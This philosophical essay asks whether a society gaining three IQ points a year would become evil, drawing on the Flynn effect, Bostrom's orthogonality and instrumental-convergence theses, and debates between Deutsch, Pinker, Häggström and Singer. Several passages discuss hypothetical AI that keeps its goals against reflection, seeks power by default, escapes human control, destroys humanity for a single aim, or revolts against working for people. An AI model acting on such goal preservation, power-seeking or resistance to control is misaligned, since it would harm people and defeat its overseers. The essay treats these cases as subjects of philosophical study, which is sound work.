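# Would a society whose average IQ rose by three points a year inevitably turn evil, and when?

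## The thought experiment and its terms

Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about whether intelligence makes people morally better, worse, or neither. One way to sharpen the disagreement is to imagine a society whose average IQ rises by three points every year for decades. Does that society inevitably turn evil and, if so, when?

In Live Science's *What If Humans Were Twice as Intelligent?*, two researchers considered a world in which the average IQ is 200. The neuroscientist Richard Haier expected the same range of personalities as now, and so not necessarily a better society. The psychologist Earl Hunt guessed that petty crime would fall while white-collar crime might grow and become more sophisticated, but noted that the officials who write and enforce safety rules would be smarter too. When it came to which side would win, he said, "Who knows?" *HIA and X-risk part 2*,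 an essay on human intelligence amplification and its dangers, covers smaller gains of 30 or 50 points. At three points a year, a society gains 30 points in ten years and 50 in about seventeen, and its average passes 200 in year 34.

### What three points a year means

An IQ is a test score that places a person relative to a reference population rather than measuring an absolute amount of intelligence. Psychologists give a new test to a large sample, ideally one that represents the whole population. They set the sample's average at 100 and its standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread, at 15 points. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) explains that the IQ of anyone who takes the test after that reflects their performance compared with the sample. A score of 115 is one standard deviation above the sample's average, or better than about 84%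 of the sample.

A society's average IQ can rise only if the scale stays fixed. Test publishers periodically release new editions, try them on a fresh sample, and set the average back to 100. If they did this every year, a society gaining three points a year would always report an average of 100. "Three points a year" therefore has to mean three points on today's scale, which compares people with those living now.

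The simplest version also has everyone rise together, adults included, so that the bell curve of scores slides upward without changing shape. Society would be much stranger if only newborns changed, with each year's children scoring three points above the last year's. After twenty years, in a population spread evenly over ages up to eighty, the overall average would have risen just 7.5 points, but the newest children would score 60 points above their parents. Hunt raised another variant, in which a tenth of the population became hugely intelligent and the rest did not change. A shared rise excludes inequality on that scale, which could do damage of its own.

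Under those assumptions, the share of people above any score *c* after *t* years is Φ((100 + 3*t* − *c*)/15), where Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a bell curve lying below the point *z* standard deviations above its mean. After five years the average is 115, and 16% of people score above 130, which is one standard deviation higher.

| Years from now | Average on today's scale | Share above 130 | Share above 160 | Share below 100 |
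|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.3% | 0.003% | 50% |
| 5 | 115 | 16% | 0.13% | 16% |
| 10 | 130 | 50% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 20 | 160 | 98% | 50% | 0.003% |
| 30 | 190 | over 99.99% | 98% | about one in a billion |

The number of people with the highest scores would grow fastest in percentage terms. In a country of 60 million people, about 1,900 would score above 160 today, about 81,000 after five years, and nearly 1.4 million after ten. Anyone worried about a few exceptionally able people therefore has reason to worry well before the average looks remarkable.

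We can keep adding three points a year, but scores above about 160 mean little. IQ scores are rankings, and a test publisher needs people who reach a given rank to make that score meaningful. Only about one person in 31,600 scores above 160 today. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter et al., 2024) used three standardization samples of an Austrian test, totaling 1,392 people. A group that size should include about two people above 145 and almost certainly nobody above 160.

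Live Science gives similar warnings about its own figure. The IQ scale does not start at zero, so 200 is not twice 100, and nobody designed the tests to yield a score that high. Hunt put the frequency of an IQ of 200 at about one in 10 billion, while a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 gives one in 76 billion. Nobody can tell which is closer, because the curve itself is an assumption at such extreme scores. The year-30 average of 190 means only that nearly everyone would outscore nearly everyone alive today. We don't know how much more such people could understand or do. If someone predicted that society would turn evil at an average of 175, no existing test could locate that point.

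### The rise that already happened

Average IQ scores rose by roughly three points a decade over the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who first documented it systematically in the 1980s. Pietschnig and Voracek pooled 271 samples from 31 countries, almost 4 million people, and found an average gain of 0.28 points a year between 1909 and 2013. That is about a tenth of the pace in the thought experiment. Over the whole period it adds up to about two standard deviations, which the imagined society would gain in its first ten years. Even the fastest change they recorded, 1.98 points a year, was slower than the thought experiment's three.

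Real IQ gains have also shrunk in recent decades. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* lists Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and the United States among the countries where scores have recently stalled or fallen.

The historical figures are hard to believe if taken at face value. A gain of two standard deviations implies that the average person of 1909 would score about 70 on recent norms, near the line at which clinicians consider diagnosing intellectual disability, yet the people of 1909 ran railways and universities. Flynn argued in 1987 that a true rise in intelligence this large should have produced a cultural renaissance, and he could not see one, though he later took a more generous view of what the scores meant.

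A more technical doubt concerns *g*, the general factor that psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. If *g* had simply gone up, each subtest score should have risen in proportion to how closely it tracks *g*. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, checked this in records of 1,187 twins from the Louisville area, tested between 1957 and 1999. They found the familiar gain of three points a decade, but eight of the eleven subtests had gained either more or less than their link to *g* would predict, with picture arrangement well above the prediction and vocabulary well below it.

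Critics call gains like these "hollow". Giangrande and colleagues reject the label because *g* is a statistical construct and other accounts of intelligence fit the data equally well. They add that the mental harm of iodine deficiency doesn't track *g* either, yet nobody dismisses it. That seems a fair reply to anyone who thinks the gains were worthless, but it leaves open how much of the rise would carry over from test puzzles to tasks such as running a government. Changes in the tests also make the gains harder to interpret. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a meta-analysis of more than 3,000 score changes up to 2025, finds changes ranging from a loss of 0.11 points a year to a gain of 0.30, depending on the ability, and cautions that old and new scores often do not measure quite the same thing.

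The Flynn effect is thus a loose precedent, because the thought experiment assumes a real gain in thinking ability, and the twentieth-century rise in IQ scores may only partly reflect such a gain. It is still the closest historical precedent, and the Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good* points out that deaths from warfare fell during much of that rise.

### Which part of intelligence rises

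"Intelligence" covers what people know, how fast they think, and how well they reason about unfamiliar problems. These can change independently. In recent data that Andrzejewski and colleagues review, verbal knowledge has risen, processing speed has stayed flat, and working memory has declined. Over a longer period, Pietschnig and Voracek found gains of 0.41 points a year on reasoning tests that require almost no prior knowledge, and half that on tests of stored knowledge.

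It matters which part of IQ rises, because theories about evil involve different parts. The theory that people do wrong out of ignorance concerns knowledge, while the theory that clever people talk themselves out of their scruples concerns reasoning ability. Speed alone seems less important, because a person who thought twice as fast, with the same knowledge and habits of argument, would mostly reach the same good and bad conclusions sooner.

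In a conversation with Walker, *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist David Deutsch agree that speed of thought is not the bottleneck, because new knowledge depends on experiments. They were discussing intelligent machines, but the same reason applies to people. A clinical trial takes the same time however quick the researchers are. A society with an average IQ of 160 would start with the libraries it had when the average was 157, and its science and moral understanding could lag far behind its test scores.

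### What would count as turning evil

People who say the society turns evil could mean bad aims, bad conduct or catastrophe. With bad aims, people come to want worse things, such as the humiliation of a minority or cruelty for its own sake. With bad conduct, people act worse although their wishes have hardly changed. Hunt's white-collar criminals, for example, want money, as embezzlers always have, but more of them can now work out how to take it without getting caught. In a catastrophe, a society's actions lead to disaster whatever anyone wanted. Conscientious researchers, for example, might accidentally release a pathogen that kills millions.

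People would not ordinarily call that last case evil, but it belongs in the discussion because much of the worry about smarter people is about exactly this, and it would kill people whatever we called it. Keeping the senses of "evil" separate also prevents evidence about one from being mistaken for evidence about another. A population with vile aims may behave well for years because its police are good. A falling murder rate is an encouraging sign about conduct, but it is almost no evidence about the odds of an engineered plague.

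The answer also depends on whose standards are used to judge the society. Values change gradually, and in thirty years the society may have dropped standards that people hold today, in which case its members would deny that anything had gone wrong. Today's standards are the natural choice because they are the ones behind the question. But judging by them could give the wrong answer, since what looks like corruption today might be an improvement that people cannot yet appreciate.

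### What "inevitably" claims

On the strongest reading of "inevitably", the society is certain to turn evil, and its average IQ cannot keep rising unless it does. One coherent story of a society that grows smarter and stays decent would refute this as a claim about logic, but refuting it as a claim about human psychology requires evidence of how people actually behave.

A weaker reading is that corruption is likely. A single case can't confirm or refute this. We would need to know how strongly intelligence and wrongdoing are correlated, and whether the correlation holds at levels of intelligence nobody has tested. The weakest reading is that corruption is possible, which hardly anyone would deny, since it is already possible at an average IQ of 100. It is easy to argue only that corruption is possible and come away believing that it is inevitable.

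The readings are also harder to tell apart over long periods. A disaster with a steady 1% chance each year has a 26% chance of striking within thirty years and a 63% chance within a hundred, so it becomes nearly certain if the society lasts long enough. This is true even if the society's average IQ never changes, so rising intelligence is to blame only if it raises the yearly chance or makes people worse than they would otherwise have been.

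### Four answers

There are four main views about what would happen. According to the independence view, how well people think and what they want are separate matters, so higher scores give no reason to expect corruption or improvement. Pinker traces this idea to David Hume, and its best-known modern form is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Deutsch is more hopeful. He argues that a creative mind must be able to change its values as well as its theories, and that a society with a tradition of criticism is good at keeping such minds from going wrong. A third, more pessimistic view is that intelligence weakens moral restraint, because clever people are better at finding excuses for what they already want to do. Others hold that smarter people are morally no worse but more dangerous, because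 they can do far more harm with the same mixture of motives.

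## The view that intelligence and values are independent

The idea that intelligence doesn't determine what people want goes back at least to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. He argued that reason serves the passions, by which he meant desires and feelings of every kind. As Bostrom (2012) summarizes Hume's view in *The Superintelligent Will*, beliefs, even about what it would be good to do, cannot move anyone to act without a desire.

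Suppose two people notice that an elderly neighbor's memory is failing. One starts checking that he has turned off the stove, and the other starts borrowing money he will forget he lent. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning. On Hume's view, thirty more IQ points would make each of them better at what they were already doing. A society that gained thirty points would likewise get better at pursuing its aims, whatever they were, and would have no new reason to change them.

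### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom turned this thought into a claim about all possible minds. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means to something else, as most people want money. Bostrom argues that intelligence and final goals are orthogonal, like the axes of a graph, because a mind's intelligence does not determine its final goals. In his words, "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal".

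Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He shows how narrow this definition is with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, and Bostrom can agree, because the man could still be a brilliant planner who, for example, schedules all his operations for Tuesdays.

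The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. A mind that badly wanted to be stupid, and could alter itself, would soon make itself less intelligent.

Bostrom also argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. Even if some beliefs, such as the belief that cruelty is wrong, motivate people without any desire, an intelligent person could have a stronger desire pulling the other way, or might never form the belief. Bostrom even grants, for argument's sake, that objective moral facts exist and that everyone who fully understands them acts on them. Even then, someone could be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty is needed to understand those facts.

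Bostrom's definition of intelligence makes the thesis very hard to refute, but also less informative. If every ability that might improve people's values counts as something other than intelligence, then by definition intelligence won't improve their values. The thought experiment raises IQ, which covers general reasoning and some knowledge as well as planning, so his definition may leave out part of what is rising.

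### Possible is not the same as likely

Bostrom adds in a note that his thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and doesn't imply that a mind with a given goal would be easy to build. Bostrom's wording supports the claim that very few pairings of high intelligence and motivation are impossible, but not the claim that a highly intelligent mind is about equally likely to have any motivation. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, separates these two claims, which readers tend to confuse.

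If the first claim is true, a society with an average IQ of 130 could in principle be kind or cruel, so neither corruption nor improvement is logically inevitable. We can't infer from the claim how likely either outcome is. Anyone who cites the orthogonality thesis as a reason to fear smarter people, or to feel reassured about them, is relying on an additional premise.

The thesis is also compatible with a strong correlation between intelligence and good values in humans. A six-foot man can weigh 130 pounds or 300, yet tall people tend to be heavier. Bostrom thinks humans are a small, tight cluster among possible minds. He compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill, whose personalities seem vastly different to us but whose brains would be hard to tell apart. We therefore learn very little about how intelligence and values are related in humans from the fact that somebody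 could conceivably build a mind that cares only about counting grains of sand.

Even a known correlation wouldn't settle what happens to the society. Suppose intelligence and honesty correlate at 0.2 today, so that people one standard deviation above average in intelligence are on average 0.2 standard deviations above average in honesty. In ten years the society gains two standard deviations of intelligence. If intelligence itself makes people honest, and continues to at the same rate, average honesty rises by 0.4 standard deviations. But if the correlation exists only because clever children more often grow up in safe, prosperous homes, and those homes make them honest, the extra IQ points don't raise average honesty at all.

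There is some reason to think that intelligence and moral values are connected. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, by the philosopher Leonard Dung, discusses Peter Railton's hypothesis that learning moral values and learning to respond well to the rest of the world depend on each other. Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, intelligence and moral ability would usually develop together, though not always.

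Dung replies that moral ability is not moral motivation. A person could give the best answer to any ethical question and have no interest in acting on it. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) accepted that a superintelligence, a mind far beyond the best human ones, could surpass us in moral thinking "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit", but he thought its motives would depend on what its designers gave it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) warns against assuming that very intelligent agents would have a primitive grasp of morality, and Dung can accept that too. The reply is logically sound, but it shows only that someone can understand morality without being motivated to act on it, and psychologists would have to study how often that happens in people.

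### How harm can follow from harmless aims

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would often seek the same means. This would make their behavior partly predictable even if they could want almost anything. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives a human analogy. We don't know what a randomly chosen person cares about, but we can guess that they value health and wealth, because these help with nearly any goal.

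A violinist who wants to found a music school has a reason to stay alive even if death itself doesn't trouble her, because she can do more for the school alive. She also has a reason to avoid anything that would change her mind, because she will do more for the school if she still cares about it in ten years. Money, better technology and greater understanding would also help. The same reasoning applies to someone who wants to build a cathedral or run a drug cartel. A more intelligent person is more likely to notice such reasons and act on them well.

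When resources are scarce, bad conduct or even catastrophe can occur without anyone having bad aims. The founders of a school and a clinic may fight over the same land, although both have admirable aims. Bostrom's extreme case is a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It has no ill will toward anyone and cooperates with people as long as that produces more digits, but it would destroy humanity if that produced more.

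How far this applies to people depends on their circumstances. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) claims that agents with most possible final goals have a "default tendency" to pursue power, provided they are good at choosing means. Bostrom notes that people already acquire far more than they need, mostly for social reasons such as status, friends and influence. His argument for *unlimited* acquisition assumes an agent that has no serious rivals and can easily turn raw matter into whatever it wants. An agent among others of similar power may lose more than it gains by expanding.

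If everyone's intelligence rises together, each person stays surrounded by equals, which is safer. If one society's average IQ rose while its neighbors' stayed at 100, the situation would be closer to Bostrom's dangerous case. That society's citizens could treat each other decently and still take what they wanted from everyone else.

Miller and colleagues think that living among equals might change an agent's final goals. They imagine a game in which an agent promises Alice a reward if she is nice to it. Once she has been nice, the agent gains nothing by paying. Alice foresees this and is mean, so the agent loses out. It would do better if it could visibly make itself hate breaking promises. A smarter agent is more likely to see this, so its intelligence would affect its goals. Miller and colleagues regard this as a counterexample to a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, in which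 any level of intelligence can go with any goal in any environment. The example does not rule out a weaker version, in which each pairing is possible in *some* environment.

People can't rewrite their desires on demand, but they can cultivate a habit of honesty, and others can partly tell whether they have it. Clever people who must deal with each other therefore have a reason to become trustworthy, but also a reason to pretend to be. A shared rise in intelligence would make people better at both faking honesty and detecting the fakes, and we can't tell from this argument which skill would improve faster.

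### Would smarter people reconsider their goals?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) object that the usual argument for fearing superintelligent machines uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its first premise is that machines may become superintelligent and escape human control, and its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon find the first plausible only if intelligence means a greater amount of the general intelligence that humans have. A superhuman chess program has no information about anything outside the board, so it is in no position to take over. They find the second plausible only if intelligence means skill at reaching a goal that someone else has supplied, so the two premises together don't support the conclusion.

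Müller and Cannon deny that general intelligence can be combined with any goal, because humans reconsider their goals, sometimes on ethical grounds, and then act differently. Someone brought up to believe that the purpose of life is counting grains of sand could one day question that belief. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a more intelligent agent would lose this ability.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that skill at reaching goals is the only kind of intelligence the argument needs. A machine that wants to make as many paperclips as possible might wonder whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. To decide, it needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and since it hasn't changed its goal yet, that standard is still the number of paperclips. Switching would almost always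 mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. It can reflect as deeply as anyone likes, and might understand perfectly well that killing everyone breaks the Ten Commandments, but it doesn't care about them.

Häggström allows for special cases, such as a stronger agent that threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the machine adopts a new goal. He also admits that his argument is slightly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal, which is part of what is in dispute.

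For a machine with one clear goal, I find Häggström's reply convincing; for people, Müller and Cannon seem closer to the truth.

Häggström attributes human flexibility to confusion about our final goals, which leads us to try out several. Bostrom likewise suspects that we let our values drift partly because we don't know exactly what they are. He gives the example of someone who decides to have a child, expecting to love the child for its own sake, though they don't even like children now. The argument that the paperclip machine would keep its goal requires that goal to be single and definite. People have many vague goals that conflict, and thinking harder can change which one they act on.

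A person whose values conflict may think carefully and still choose the worse one. For example, a man torn between ambition and loyalty to a friend may abandon the friend.

Häggström argues that greater intelligence would guarantee moral improvement only if moral truths existed, sufficiently intelligent agents could discover them, and anyone who knew them would act on them. He calls these conditions the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that they all hold. The last one looks especially demanding for people. As *Against Coercion* (2026) points out, people can break moral laws, unlike physical laws, and that is why we blame them when they do.

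Some philosophers hold that a person who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have some motivation to avoid it. Dung replies with the case of an ethics professor who gives excellent moral advice and feels no pull to follow it. Those philosophers can say that the professor isn't making sincere moral judgments, but he behaves just as badly however we describe him.

### Where changing goals might lead

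We can use a model by Häggström, based on a suggestion from Stuart Armstrong, to picture where a society's goals might end up if they change as it gets smarter. Every possible goal is a point in a space, and an agent's changing goals trace a path through it. Some points are end points, where a path can settle. If the orthogonality thesis is right, almost any point can be an end point, so an agent can keep nearly any goal it starts with. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is right, there is only one end point, and every sufficiently intelligent agent heads for it. There might also be no end points, in which case goals never stop changing. Or there might be a moderate number, in which case an agent's final goal depends on where it starts, much as the side of a mountain on which rain falls determines which sea it reaches.

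Häggström had machines in mind, but the picture suits a society too. To establish that corruption is inevitable, someone would have to show that every path from our present values leads to evil. If there are several end points, some good and some bad, the values and institutions a society starts with could decide which one it reaches. If there are none, its values might become terrible for a period and then improve. Rising intelligence might also only move the society faster along a path it was already on. Nobody knows how many end points human societies have, or whether they have any.

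### The objection from evolution

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects the idea that intelligence and values are separate. He argues that the two evolved together in living things because both keep the organism alive and reproducing. An animal that spits out a bitter berry is both evaluating the berry and predicting that it may be poisonous. Eyesight is also selective, picking out dangers and opportunities and ignoring most of the background.

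Heylighen adds that no mind could cope without values to direct its attention. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Real life offers far more options than chess, and a thinker who tried to examine them all would never act. This difficulty is known as the frame problem. Values help by marking a few options as worth considering.

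He uses the same point against instrumental convergence. An agent that set out to eliminate every obstacle to its plans would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs and nesting birds, and each remedy would create new problems. Replacing wood with metal, for example, stops the termites but creates a rust problem. Humans avoid this obsession because they have many values that restrain each other. They eat freely when they are hungry, but once they are less hungry they remember that they want to lose weight.

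Heylighen makes a good case that intelligence needs *some* values, but he does not show that it needs good ones. By his own account, natural selection also gave us selfishness and a desire for dominance, which he blames for wars, coups and poisonings. Such values can direct attention very efficiently, as when a courtier's ambition to seize the throne leads him to focus on the people he needs to flatter and watch.

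His argument against instrumental convergence also proves less than he wants. Nobody can list every obstacle, but people don't need such a list to see that money and allies help with most plans. His point about competing values is stronger. A society of people who want many things is less likely to sacrifice everything to one of them than a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and a higher IQ would not by itself reduce the number of things people want.

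### People with inherited drives

In his 2012 paper, Bostrom considers a case close to the thought experiment, in which a digital mind is copied from a human brain and then enhanced. He thinks it might keep its human motives even after it became superintelligent, though a careless enhancement procedure could corrupt them. People in the imagined society would also start with human motives, such as hunger, love for their children, loyalty to their own group, resentment of freeloaders and concern for their reputations, and they would still have these motives with thirty more IQ points.

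Evolution would have little time to alter these drives, since thirty years is about one human generation. Even if Heylighen is right that intelligence and values developed together over millions of years, a sudden rise in intelligence need not produce a matching change in values. People would use their greater intelligence to act on concern for children and anger at cheats, but also on greed and the wish to dominate.

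Applying this view to the society assumes that whatever raises intelligence doesn't also change temperament. Better schooling teaches more than reasoning, and a drug that improved people's thinking might also dull their feelings. If the society changed for the worse after taking such a drug, the cause might be the side effects rather than the higher intelligence.

Dung suggests that we could think of human final goals as basic biological drives, like those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise however much they reflect. Humans would then fit the orthogonality thesis. But he also allows that the thesis might be true of AI and false of humans. That possibility is worth taking seriously because most of the aims we would call evil are not basic drives. People come to want to expel a minority from the country, for example, because they fear for their families, feel loyal to their own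 group, and believe that the minority is poisoning the wells. If they stop believing that the wells are being poisoned, the aim may disappear while the fear and loyalty remain.

The independence view is therefore most convincing about drives and least convincing about the aims that people form from drives and beliefs. Deutsch goes further and denies that any goal can stay fixed while knowledge grows. Even on the more modest view, rising intelligence could change what a society wants by changing what its people believe. But a clever population might be as likely to invent a better story about the wells as to see through the old one.

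## The view that knowledge makes people better

People who expect a smarter society to become kinder think that much cruelty rests on mistakes, so people who are better at finding mistakes will gradually become less cruel. For example, they think a smarter public would usually see through a false story about poisoned wells, because it would keep asking the story's defenders why so many people drink from the wells and stay healthy.

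### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch told the science journalist John Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that "all evils are due to a lack of knowledge" and that reason and science can supply that knowledge. He counts war among those evils and thinks only the laws of physics could stop people from learning how to end it.

Deutsch's claim covers what other people don't know as well as what the wrongdoer doesn't know. A poisoner knows that poison kills, which makes the claim sound naive, but other people may not know how to catch poisoners or how to raise children who never want to poison anyone. A smarter society would probably get better at catching poisoners, but that would improve its conduct and not its aims. Its aims would improve only if knowledge changed what people want, and the rest of Deutsch's argument is about how it could.

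Deutsch relies on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and then criticize the guesses. In Popper's view, people never prove a theory but keep it because it has survived every objection so far. Deutsch told the writer Sam Harris (2016), in *Surviving the Cosmos*, that morality grows in the same way, and that we begin changing our inborn desires and aversions almost at once. For example, we have an inborn fear of heights, yet some people jump out of airplanes for fun because they know the parachute will probably open.

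Deutsch therefore rejects the idea that morality rests on a few basic, unchangeable urges. Each generation inherits moral ideas, runs into problems with them and tries to correct them. A father whose parents beat him for disobedience may beat his own son, notice that this makes the boy sly rather than obedient, hear a friend argue that it is cruel, and stop. His son then starts from a better idea of how to raise children.

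The last step in the argument is that a creative mind can't keep its goals fixed. Deutsch argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that goals are ideas, which people revise as they learn. A chess program looks only for moves that lead to a win, but a person can decide mid-game that playing an interesting game is better than winning, or stop and invent a new game. If goals are ideas, criticism can improve them as it improves other ideas.

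The parachutist example shows that people can overcome an inborn aversion, but it does not show that they overcome only the aversions they would be better off without. Recruits to a death squad may overcome their horror of killing in much the same way. Deutsch's argument requires that criticism improve people's values, and whether it does depends a great deal on who gets to criticize.

### The exchange with Pinker

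In the 2023 conversation with Walker, Pinker challenged the claim that creative minds must be able to change their goals. Deutsch had said that artificial general intelligences (AGIs), machines that could think about anything a person can, would be people, and that they would revolt as slaves do if we forced them to work for us. Pinker, who sides with Hume, asked why they would mind. He argued that a machine could compose melodies or look for cures without wanting freedom, unless its makers gave it that wish.

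Deutsch answered that in 1900 nobody who wanted abundant electricity would have guessed that the uranium atom could supply it, so a machine incapable of thinking about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Because nobody can foresee which ideas a problem will require, he said, a mind that solves new problems must be free to consider any idea. Pinker accepted this for knowledge but asked why it should hold for goals, since a thermostat pursues a temperature without questioning it. Deutsch replied that a thermostat isn't creative. A creative mind in 1900 would have to choose between steam, electrochemistry and solar energy, and to choose well it would need values it could change.

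Pinker's argument is stronger on this point. Steam, batteries and solar panels are all ways of getting electricity, and an engineer can switch from one to another without doubting that she wants electricity. The example shows that people must be free to change their means. An embezzler can also keep finding new ways to falsify the books without reconsidering whether he wants the money.

But the engineer probably wants more than electricity. She may also want miners to be safe and the city's air to be clean, and when she chooses between coal and solar power she has to decide how much she cares about each. A practical problem can change how much a person cares about each of her aims, even if it doesn't give her a new one. Deutsch's claim is therefore more plausible for people than for a machine that Pinker's engineers have given a single task.

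*David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*, an interview released by the podcaster Reuben Adams in February 2026, covers the same dispute. Deutsch's view that AGIs would be no more dangerous than humans puzzled Adams. They discuss whether the values of AGIs and humans would converge, how to test a moral theory, and whether moral arguments always change what people do. The last two questions are also the hardest for anyone who expects a smarter human society to be a better one.

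### Why Deutsch thinks intelligence is not enough

Deutsch does not claim that clever people become good whatever society they live in. He told Pinker that every civilization has had to accommodate creative people without falling apart, and that most did so by crushing creativity. The Enlightenment's better way was what Popper called traditions of criticism, settled habits and institutions that let people challenge their rulers, their experts and each other. The phrase sounds contradictory because traditions keep things the same and critics try to change them. In democracies, 51% of voters have not taxed the other 49% into starvation, though that prediction once seemed a decisive argument that democracy couldn't work.

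Deutsch's main evidence that intelligence is not enough comes from prehistory. He argues in his essay that our ancestors could already think creatively before modern humans appeared, because nobody can copy something as complicated as making a fire without understanding what each step is for. Their children must have been inventive too, or they could not have learned to speak. But for hundreds of thousands of years, almost nothing improved within a lifetime. Deutsch blames cultures that trained children to dread anything new, until they knew no morality except obedience.

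This is speculation about people who left no written records, and small, scattered populations might explain much of the delay. Deutsch grants that larger populations make faster progress, but he points to ancient Athens, which achieved far more than its size would suggest. Whatever the cause, people with capable brains evidently went a very long time without making the kind of progress he hopes for.

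He also told Harris that people had tried several times to establish a tradition of criticism, and that only the European Enlightenment succeeded. One success in several attempts is weak evidence that moral progress is inevitable. A society that banned dissent could reach an average IQ of 130 and still behave as it did at 100.

Deutsch worries that even societies with such traditions don't understand them. He compares their members to passengers on a submarine who think they are on a motorboat and want to open the hatches for a better view. Smarter passengers would at least be more likely to work out that they were underwater, which may be the best reason for someone with his views to welcome a rise in IQ.

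### Singer's escalator of reason

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer says that evolution gave people some concern for their relatives, for those who return favors, and for members of their own group, but little reason to care about strangers on another continent. He thinks people come to care about those strangers partly because they argue.

Suppose two farmers in a village both want water from a stream. If one says that he should have it because he is himself, he will persuade nobody, since the other can say the same. He needs a reason the rest of the village could accept, such as that his field is dry. He will then struggle to refuse water to a neighbor whose field is drier. Later he may notice that the fields in the next village downstream are dry too. His village is only one among many, just as he is only one villager among many. Singer believes that the same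 reasoning extends to all of humanity, and then to every animal that can suffer.

He compares beginning to reason with stepping onto an escalator whose top we can't see. People start giving reasons because they have to settle disputes with their neighbors, but they don't control what those reasons imply. Someone might likewise learn to count to keep track of her sheep and end up proving that there is no largest prime number. A more intelligent population should notice more of what its existing claims imply. Pinker sides with Hume against Deutsch, but he likes this argument enough to have proposed a "moral Flynn effect", in which better reasoning made people more humane.

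Consistency alone may not take the farmer that far. He could say that everyone should favor their own village, a rule that treats all villages alike and that he can follow without contradicting himself. Singer would ask why a person's village should matter more than their thirst, and the farmer might answer that a life without special loyalties would hardly be worth living. Many people who have thought hard about the question agree with the farmer, at least in part.

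The farmer also only has to justify himself to people whose agreement he needs. If the downstream village is too weak to cause trouble, he can take the water without discussing it. Animals can't argue at all. Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, an essay partly sympathetic to Deutsch, mentions the "vast ocean of suffering" that humans have imposed on other intelligent species. Our ability to reason has not stopped us, although arguments like Singer's have persuaded some people to give up meat.

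### Is there anything to discover?

Each of Häggström's three conditions for guaranteed moral improvement may look plausible, but all of them have to hold. If you are 80% sure that there are moral truths, 80% sure that smarter people would find any that exist, and 80% sure that they would then act on them, you should be only about 51% sure of all three. If any of the conditions is false, this reason for expecting improvement fails, but that isn't a reason to expect corruption.

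Harris thinks that some moral truths are obvious. He once asked a bioethicist to imagine an island whose people remove the eyes of every third child because their scripture tells them to. She replied that nobody could ever say they were wrong. Harris holds that morality concerns the well-being of conscious creatures, which blinding children plainly doesn't promote. But this persuades only people who already accept that morality concerns well-being, and the island's priests would say that it concerns obedience to God.

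The psychologist Lance Bush, whose comments Deep Dish reprints, asks why criticism should bring people's values together. Deutsch's admirers say that we criticize moral ideas and keep the best ones, but Bush points out that people disagree about what is best. Nobody expects criticism to produce agreement on a favorite color or the best music. Someone who expects it to do so in morality seems to assume that there are moral facts to discover, which anti-realists deny.

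The essay tentatively offers a reply from Deutsch. Philosophers have often said that no collection of facts logically implies a moral conclusion. Deutsch answers that no collection of observations logically implies a scientific theory either. The fact that the sun has risen every morning so far doesn't strictly imply that it will rise tomorrow, but nobody gives up astronomy for that reason. Facts can still cast doubt on explanations. If an enslaved person had written a bestselling book, it would not have disproved the claim that providence intended black people to be slaves, but it would have upset many readers' explanations of slavery and led them to question other things they believed about black people and about what a good society is.

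An anti-realist can accept all of this. Readers of the book would have lost a false belief about what black people could do, and the moral belief depended on it. A planter who wanted free labor and didn't care whether he could justify it might have read the book and changed nothing. Criticism can bring people together when they disagree about the facts, but it may not help when they agree about the facts and want different things.

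Deep Dish also draws on the philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, who holds that goodness is a quality of experience. On her view, we know that suffering is bad directly, by experiencing it, rather than by inference. This would give morality a foundation that doesn't vary with taste. But when I have a toothache, I learn directly only about my own pain. I need a further step, perhaps Singer's, to conclude that I should care about a stranger's toothache.

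Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of metaethicists, the philosophers who study what morality is, accepted or leaned toward moral realism and 26% anti-realism. Even if there were no moral truths, criticism could bring people's values much closer together in a human society, because nearly everyone wants to avoid pain and hunger and to see their children survive. These shared wants would probably do less to settle deep disagreements, such as how much a cow's suffering matters.

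### Would smarter people find moral truths?

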